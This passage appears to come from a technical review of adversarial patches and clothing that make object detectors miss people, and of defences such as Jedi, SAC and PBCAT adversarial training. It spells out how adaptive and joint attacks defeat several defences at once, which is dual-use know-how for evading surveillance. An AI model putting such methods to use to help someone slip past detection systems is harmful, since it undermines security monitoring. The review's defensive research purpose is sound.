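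A filmed test could measure how much the assumption matters for clothes. Researchers would print the same pattern as a small square, a large board and a full outfit, each in a garish and a muted version. If the assumption weakens the defences that search for patches, they should do worse against the large and muted versions, even after allowing for how well each version fools the undefended detector.

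### The same detector behind every defence

Eight of the nine defences in the clothing trial leave the weights of Faster R-CNN unchanged. Each cleans the image, adds a frame to it or limits activity inside the network. If such a defence misses the pattern, the pattern reaches the same network that the attacker has learned to fool. The eight should therefore fail together, while the adversarially trained detector, which has different weights, should behave differently. The rendered textures made for the undefended detector and for FNC produced this result.

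One would also expect changing the detector to matter more than changing the defence. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested the same defences on a normally trained and an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, and attacked every combination adaptively. The table gives AP against rendered AdvTexture clothes.

| Added defence | Normally trained detector | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 29.1% |
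| SAC | 0.3% | 26.1% |
| APE | 0.8% | 35.6% |
| IDBD | 2.1% | 35.8% |
| NAPGuard | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Jedi | 2.3% | 28.6% |
| LGS | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| ASD | 15.9% | 70.1% |

None of the six older defences raised the normally trained detector's AP by as much as 4 points. Switching to an adversarially trained detector raised AP by 25 to 41 points with each defence. Defences help more against a small patch. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, adding Jedi to the normally trained detector raised AP from 37.0% to 64.4%, while adversarial training without Jedi raised it to 55.5%.

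This is the strongest support for the shared-detector explanation, but the comparison is not neutral because adversarial training is itself a defence. Comparing two normally trained detectors would be fairer, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues report one such result. They tested detectors against an adaptive version of the patch of Thys and colleagues. RF-DETR, a recent detector, had an AP of 72.7% without any defence, and Faster R-CNN scored lower with each of the eight defences they added. They did not test RF-DETR against adversarial clothes.

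For SAC and NAPGuard, the shared assumption and the shared detector probably both contribute to the failure. The defence misses the cloth, and the detector then fails as it would have without the defence. Outlining the clothes by hand in the existing footage, painting them grey and running the undefended detector would show how much a better search could help. If the detector still missed the wearer, no defence that only blanks out the pattern could have helped.

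Running the same footage through other normally trained detectors would take just as little effort. If they detected the wearer, that would confirm that the outfit's effect depends on Faster R-CNN.

### Several weaknesses in one pattern

The clearest sign that the defences have separate weaknesses comes from filmed clothes from two earlier studies, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, both made to attack the undefended detector. Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran 192 frames of each through a normally trained Faster R-CNN with various defences. The table shows AP for five of the setups.

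| Defence | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| SAC | 60.8% | 5.9% |
| ASD | 85.9% | 19.0% |
| LGS | 0.4% | 98.8% |
| Jedi | 80.4% | 92.9% |

SAC helped greatly against AdvTexture and not at all against AdvCaT, while LGS did the reverse, so no single weakness can explain these results. Both attacks use clothing that covers most of the body, so wide coverage alone doesn't defeat these defences.

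If the defences have separate weaknesses, an attacker has to combine several attacks in one pattern, which should make the attack on each defence weaker. The joint outfit was slightly weaker than the outfits made for a single defence. It beat adversarial training in 83 frames, compared with 98 for the outfit made only for that defence, and it beat FNC in just one frame fewer than the outfit made only for FNC. The difference may have been small because a whole outfit has plenty of room for different features.

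The outfit made for adversarial training complicates this picture because it succeeded in at least 46.88% of frames against every defence, though it was optimised against only one of the nine. A pattern strong enough to fool the most resistant detector may also fool the others without being tailored to each.

The results favour a mixture of the three explanations. Most of the defences do too little to stop a strong attack on the detector they share, and some do nothing because they do not detect the clothes as a patch. Adversarial training has a different weakness, which the joint outfit also exploits. "Common vulnerability" fairly describes the outcome, but the evidence does not point to a single flaw that a designer could repair.

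Researchers could measure how much the defences' weaknesses overlap by optimising patterns against two, four and then six defences at once, at several patch sizes, and testing each pattern on the defences left out. If the weaknesses are separate, each added defence should make the pattern less effective against the others, especially on a small patch, and many of the defences left out should still work. Adding defences should make little difference to the pattern's effectiveness if they all share one weakness, and the pattern should also defeat the defences left out.

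### Defences that held up under adaptive attack

In the 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi held up relatively well against attacks designed to defeat them, while SAC and LGS were easier to bypass. If all six defences shared an easily exploited weakness, these adaptive attacks should have beaten the first four too.

The benchmark gives a reason why each defence survived. Jedi detects high entropy and Zmask detects excessive activity inside the network, and suppressing either trait also weakens the patch's attack. PAD relies on Segment Anything, a model whose complexity makes it hard to calculate how to adjust the patch. DIFFender uses a diffusion model whose randomness makes the attacker's calculations vary between runs.

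The first reason concerns the attack itself, but the other two may only mean that the attacker's calculations worked poorly. According to the benchmark's supplement, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks that the designers of Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender had published against their own defences. For PAD, they penalised patches that differed from their surroundings, without calculating gradients through the defence. SAC and NutNet were also tested with their own designers' attacks, and SAC still failed, so such attacks are not always weak. But Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen defences that withstood their designers' attacks, and the benchmark did not test any of the four surviving defences with a comparable independent attack.

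The adaptive attack described in *DIFFender* is a reason to doubt the defence's result. The attack averages over random runs and uses BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which often means calculating gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. Chiang and colleagues had already used BPDA to break Digital Watermarking.

The shortcut works well when a defence changes the image only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that it suits blurring and compression but not diffusion models, which alter even clean images so much that the shortcut no longer approximates what the defence does. An attack that relies on it may then fail even when a better attack would succeed.

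This has already happened with defences that use diffusion models to remove faint noise from a whole image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced the approximation with gradients calculated through the defence itself. This cut the accuracy of one defence, GDMP, to 24.06%, well below the figure its designers had reported. *ADBM* (2024) attacked another, DiffPure, with full gradients and many random runs, and lowered its accuracy under attack from the 71.29% first reported to 45.83%. Neither paper tested patches, but DIFFender's survival is weak evidence until someone attacks it in the same way.

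Jedi held up in the benchmark but failed against the joint outfit, and the size of the pattern could explain the difference. Zhang, Chang and colleagues attacked Jedi adaptively with four kinds of pattern on the same normally trained detector. AP was 64.4% against the patch of Thys and colleagues, 27.4% against the larger AdvTshirt patch, 2.3% against AdvTexture clothes and 0.7% against AdvCaT clothes. Lowering the entropy may weaken a small patch considerably, whereas an outfit can make up for a weaker pattern with its greater area. These attacks used an approximate gradient, so a better one might lower even the 64.4%.

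Size and adaptation do not fully explain the results. Jedi's AP was only 5.32% even against the rendered texture made for the undefended detector. In filmed tests, though, Jedi did well against the AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, which cover just as much of the body. The success against AdvCaT is odd because a four-colour print should have low entropy, leaving little for Jedi to detect.

Neither team filmed clothes optimised against Jedi, so the lowest detection rate an attacker could force on Jedi in front of a camera is unknown. They did not test PAD, DIFFender or Zmask against any clothes.

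## Adversarial training and other candidates for a defence that survives

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights, whereas most defences against patches leave them alone and try to remove or dampen the pattern. Developers attack the detector throughout its training so that it learns to find people in spite of the attack. The finished detector has no extra parts and runs as fast as an ordinary one. In the clothing trial by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training was the most successful of the nine defences at 4 m, although that detector had trained only on faint noise. PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training) trains on patches as well as noise and does much better in software tests.

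### A minimum over weights of a maximum over attacks

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make a detector's average error small. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep the error small under the worst attack the developers allow:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is a training image, y the correct boxes and labels, f the detector and L its error. The attack δ is a change to the image, and E averages over the training images. The attacker chooses δ to maximise L (the inner problem), and developers choose the weights of f to minimise the resulting average (the outer problem). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with one or more gradient steps on the pixels, then take a step on the weights, and repeat.

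The limits on δ determine what the detector learns to withstand. The detector in the clothing trial came from an earlier method, AdvOD, which lets δ cover the whole image but changes each pixel by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of the full range. To train against patches, developers confine the attack with a mask M, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and allow a much larger change β inside it. The inner problem then becomes

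max over δ of L(f(x + δ ⊙ M; θ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ β

An adversarially trained detector is easier to test fairly than most other defended detectors because it is an ordinary network, so the tester can calculate its gradients without approximating any step.

### How PBCAT builds its training attacks

The first methods for training on patches were for classifiers, and they tried many positions to find the most damaging one. This becomes expensive in object detection because each image contains several objects. For n objects, k attack steps and t candidate positions, one of these methods needs n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network for every update. With five objects, ten steps and ten positions, that is 550 passes. Li, Zhu and colleagues, who describe their method in *PBCAT*, need only one. Their training program works as follows:

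1. It gives each object in the image a 50% chance of carrying a patch.
2. It places a square at random near the middle of the object's bounding box. The side of the square is √2/5, or 0.28, times the diagonal of the box. A fixed position would give away where the box is, and the detector might learn to look for the patch and not the object.
3. It divides the square into 8 × 8 sub-patches and calculates how strongly the detector's error depends on the pixels in each. It keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest average gradients and leaves the other 32 out of the patch attack.
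4. It adjusts the pixels in the chosen sub-patches to increase the error, by up to 64/255, or a quarter of the full range.
5. It adds faint noise to the whole image, limited to 4/255 per pixel as in AdvOD.
6. It adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the error on the attacked image.

A single backward pass computes the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. The program reuses each batch of images eight times and carries the attack over from one round to the next. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD.

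The 32 chosen sub-patches have the same total area as the baseline patch in the Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) size experiment, since half of (√2/5)² is 0.2². For a person 1.8 m tall in a box 0.6 m wide, they cover 13% of the box and are scattered over a square 54 cm across. Only the faint noise covers the whole body, so PBCAT doesn't train on strong patterns that large.

### Why larger training patches backfire

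Li and colleagues tried training detectors on larger patches to make them more robust to large patterns. They enlarged the square in step 2, using 16 sub-patches instead of 64. The table gives the average precision (AP) of each resulting detector under adaptive attack with AdvPatch and the clothing patterns AdvTexture and AdvCaT.

| Side of the square, relative to the box's diagonal | Side for a person 1.8 m tall | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
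|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 54 cm | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| 0.42 | 80 cm | 80.4% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.57 | 107 cm | 63.4% | 24.6% | 43.6% |

Making the square 1.5 times as wide helped slightly against AdvPatch but not against the adversarial clothes. Doubling its width halved AP against AdvTexture and also made the detector worse against the small AdvPatch.

Li and colleagues guess at two causes. The network may have too little capacity to learn from such strong attacks, or a large patch may destroy so much of the object that too little is left to learn from. The second cause resembles the occlusion limit on certified defences, since a square 107 cm wide is much wider than the 60 cm box around the person and can hide the person.

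But lost information probably isn't the whole explanation. The program attacks only half of the square, and the usual limit of 64/255 leaves the object partly visible through the patch. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues kept the square at its normal size but attacked 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50%. This increased the attacked area by only 40%, yet AP against AdvTexture fell from 60.2% to 19.0%. In the middle row of the table, the attacked area more than doubles, but AP falls by less than 2 points. Attacking only 30% of the sub-patches also reduced AP, to 43.7%.

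The results have no simple relationship to the attacked area. Each setting has only one figure, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. Training a larger network on the doubled squares would test the idea about capacity.

### Results under adaptive digital attack

With its normal settings, PBCAT gave Faster R-CNN an AP of 77.6% against AdvPatch and, against the two clothing attacks, 60.2% for AdvTexture and 56.4% for AdvCaT. Li and colleagues optimised all three attacks against the defended detector. They tested ten defences without adversarial training in the same way, and AP with these was between 19.3% and 64.4% against AdvPatch but never above 6.0% against either clothing attack. No other defence in the comparison came close to PBCAT against the clothes. Even with PBCAT, the clothes lowered AP considerably from the 92.5% measured on the same rendered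 person without an attack.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of PBCAT to see which ones mattered. They did not list a noise-only version, but AdvOD serves as one because PBCAT closely follows AdvOD's training recipe.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
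| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the sub-patches, and noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

(Two of the paper's tables give 63.3% instead of 60.2% for full PBCAT against AdvTexture.)

Training on square patches alone achieved almost nothing, even against a square patch. Faint noise alone did far better, although it looks nothing like a printed pattern. Adding square patches to the noise improved the detector's performance against AdvPatch but worsened it against both kinds of clothes. Training with randomly chosen sub-patches worked better than noise alone against AdvCaT but worse against AdvTexture. Patch training helped against both kinds of clothes only when the program chose the sub-patches by their gradients. Li and colleagues do not explain why the choice matters so much. Scattered pieces may stop the detector from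 learning to ignore one compact square, but that would not explain why random pieces, which are also scattered, did poorly against AdvTexture.

The results also depend heavily on the number of sub-patches. When the program treated every pixel as its own sub-patch, AP against AdvTexture fell to 20.4%, while AP against AdvCaT rose slightly to 59.4%. The normal settings, 64 sub-patches with half of them attacked, gave the best average over the same three attacks used for the main results. The defence may therefore be somewhat weaker than those results suggest, and an attack not used to choose the settings would be a better test.

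PBCAT's robustness has limits even against small patches. Li and colleagues optimised a separate patch for every object in the COCO photographs, using 200 gradient steps, with each patch covering 1% to 5% of the object's box. AP for people was 34.5% with PBCAT, 30.1% with AdvOD and 17.5% without a defence. This attack is much less practical than AdvPatch because it needs a new patch for every photograph.

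### Weaker results on other detectors

Li and colleagues also trained FCOS and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. They used a smaller square (0.2 times the diagonal) and a lower limit on pixel changes inside it (32/255).

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, no attacks | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, AdvOD | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
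| DN-DETR, no attacks | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, AdvOD | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT has the highest AP in every column for both detectors, but AP was still only 26.0% for FCOS against AdvCaT and 16.8% for DN-DETR against AdvTexture. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can choose the pattern that works best against it, so each detector's lowest AP matters most.

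AdvOD's results are even more uneven. It lowered FCOS's AP against AdvPatch from 53.9% to 29.9% and gave DN-DETR no protection against adversarial clothes. The large benefit of noise training in the clothing trial may therefore be partly specific to Faster R-CNN.

PBCAT has not been tried on the YOLO family, which many person-detection studies use. Li and colleagues say that to adversarially train a detector successfully, one has to start from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Such networks exist for standard designs like ResNet-50, but Li and colleagues found none for the custom networks inside current YOLO models. The starting network may matter a lot. They ran MTD, another noise-training method, without one of these pre-trained networks, and it kept only 1.4% against AdvTexture, compared with 30.5% for AdvOD.

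### What the filmed evidence for PBCAT can show

For their physical test, Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four existing videos from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT teams, one indoors and one outdoors for each type of clothing. The undefended Faster R-CNN often missed the wearer, while the PBCAT detector found them in most frames. The paper gives no detection rate and relies mainly on the argument that a defence that works against digital attacks should also work against physical ones.

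The clothes in these videos were made to fool the undefended detector, so someone who knew about PBCAT could design better ones. In the clothing trial, AdvOD missed the wearer in about 5% of frames when the clothes were made for the undefended detector, and in about 77% when they were made to fool AdvOD. PBCAT's own digital tests show a similar gap for patches. FCOS trained with PBCAT had an AP of 58.0% against a patch made for it, but about 80% against patches made for the other two PBCAT-trained detectors.

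Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran the AdvOD detector on 12 existing videos of the same two types of clothing. Its AP was very high without any further defence, and it reached 100% on both types when they added their blurring defence, ASD. AdvOD therefore passes the filmed test that PBCAT passed, even though it misses three quarters of frames when the clothes are designed to fool it. PBCAT's success on these videos rules out a complete failure on film, but it can't show that PBCAT is harder to beat than AdvOD.

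The digital results for PBCAT are also incomplete, because both clothing patterns restrict the attacker. AdvTexture has to repeat across the cloth, and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. The texture in the clothing trial had neither restriction, and AdvOD kept only 5.97% against it, compared with 30.5% and 39.6% against the two restricted patterns. The trial used the same rendering method and background photographs as PBCAT's test of AdvCaT, so most of the drop probably comes from the attacker's extra freedom.

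Every camouflage print is also a possible free texture, so the best free texture should lower AP at least as much as the best camouflage, leaving aside the trial's penalty on abrupt changes between pixels. PBCAT's AP against a free texture made for it should therefore be at most the 56.4% it kept against AdvCaT, and could be much lower. For example, about 8% would remain if PBCAT lost the same proportion as AdvOD, though it may not.

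Three of the five researchers who ran the clothing trial also worked on PBCAT, but the trial did not include it. The researchers wrote in their paper on the trial that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed adversarial training specifically to defend detectors against physical attacks, so they may have run the experiments before PBCAT was developed.

No later test appears to have filled this gap. Zhang, Chang and colleagues come closest. They added ASD to the AdvOD detector, and under adaptive digital attack the combination's AP was about 10 points higher than PBCAT's against both AdvPatch and AdvTexture. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two papers' figures for AdvOD alone agree to within 2 points. However, the team's filmed tests of ASD used only the existing clothes. Wang and colleagues tested their later AdvTiles camouflage only on undefended detectors.

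*ARMOR* (2026) describes robust training for a different task, finding cars in aerial photographs, and tests it with printed patches on car roofs. The attacker has the training data and the original detector, but apparently not the weights that ARMOR produces, so the patch is not adapted to the defence. The printed patch was nearly as effective as the digital one, another sign that printing does not always weaken an attack much.

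We would learn far more about PBCAT from two tests than from the four videos. The easier one is to run it on the existing footage from the clothing trial, which includes outfits made against AdvOD. If PBCAT missed the wearer in most of those frames, that would show it fails against adversarial clothing, with no need to make new clothes. If it found the wearer, someone would still have to run the second test, which is to optimise a free texture against PBCAT itself, print it and film it.

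### A second sensor

A thermal camera records heat, so a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera should have little effect on it. Zhu and colleagues designed an outfit that targets both cameras, using printed squares and squares of aluminium film. The attacker has to compromise, because a square covered in film cannot also carry a colour chosen to fool the ordinary camera.

Zhu and colleagues attacked detectors that combine the two images at different stages. Early fusion merges the images, middle fusion merges the features inside the network, and late fusion merges the predictions. They also attacked a pair of YOLOv11 detectors that work separately, one on each image. The tests used 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos of five volunteers, filmed indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at 2 to 15 m. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer.

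| Clothing | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Ordinary camera alone | Thermal camera alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random pattern of fabric and film | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The controls make this stronger evidence than most filmed trials. A random pattern of the same materials hid people no better than ordinary clothes, so the optimised pattern caused nearly all the extra misses. The confidence threshold of 0.6, slightly stricter than the usual 0.5, raises every figure in the table somewhat.

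Combining the images did not protect the fused detectors. Keeping the two detectors separate and raising an alarm when either one finds a person might work better, because the wearer escapes only when both miss. The figures in the last two columns imply that both would miss in at least 26% and at most 61% of cases, depending on how much their failures overlap. Zhu and colleagues do not report the exact figure, although they could calculate it from the same images. The rule would also combine the false alarms of both detectors.

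An unusual detector design also gives little lasting protection. In software tests, patterns made for any one of the fused detectors hid the person from the YOLOv11 pair in at most 1% of images. But when Zhu and colleagues optimised a single pattern on all four systems together, it succeeded against each in at least 96% of images. Zhang and colleagues had used the same approach for their joint outfit.

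Zhu and colleagues also tried eight defences against their clothes, including Jedi, NAPGuard, PAD and an early form of adversarial training, but not PBCAT. The attack still succeeded in at least 70% of cases.

### A moving camera

A robot or a car can also move its camera and look again. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to choose each new viewpoint and combine the information from all of them. They tested it only on rendered faces, objects and vehicles, so there is no evidence yet from physical tests.

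Patch size mattered in these tests too. The network had trained on patches that covered 10% of a face image. One attack aims to stop the system from recognising a person from any of several viewpoints. It succeeded in 13.5% of cases when patches covered 8% of the image, 14.6% at 10% and 34.0% at 12%. Without the defence, it succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases.

Moving the camera helps when the new view shows more of the object and less of the patch. Adversarial clothes offer no such view, because the pattern runs all the way round the body. A fixed surveillance camera cannot move, though it can capture other views if the person turns.
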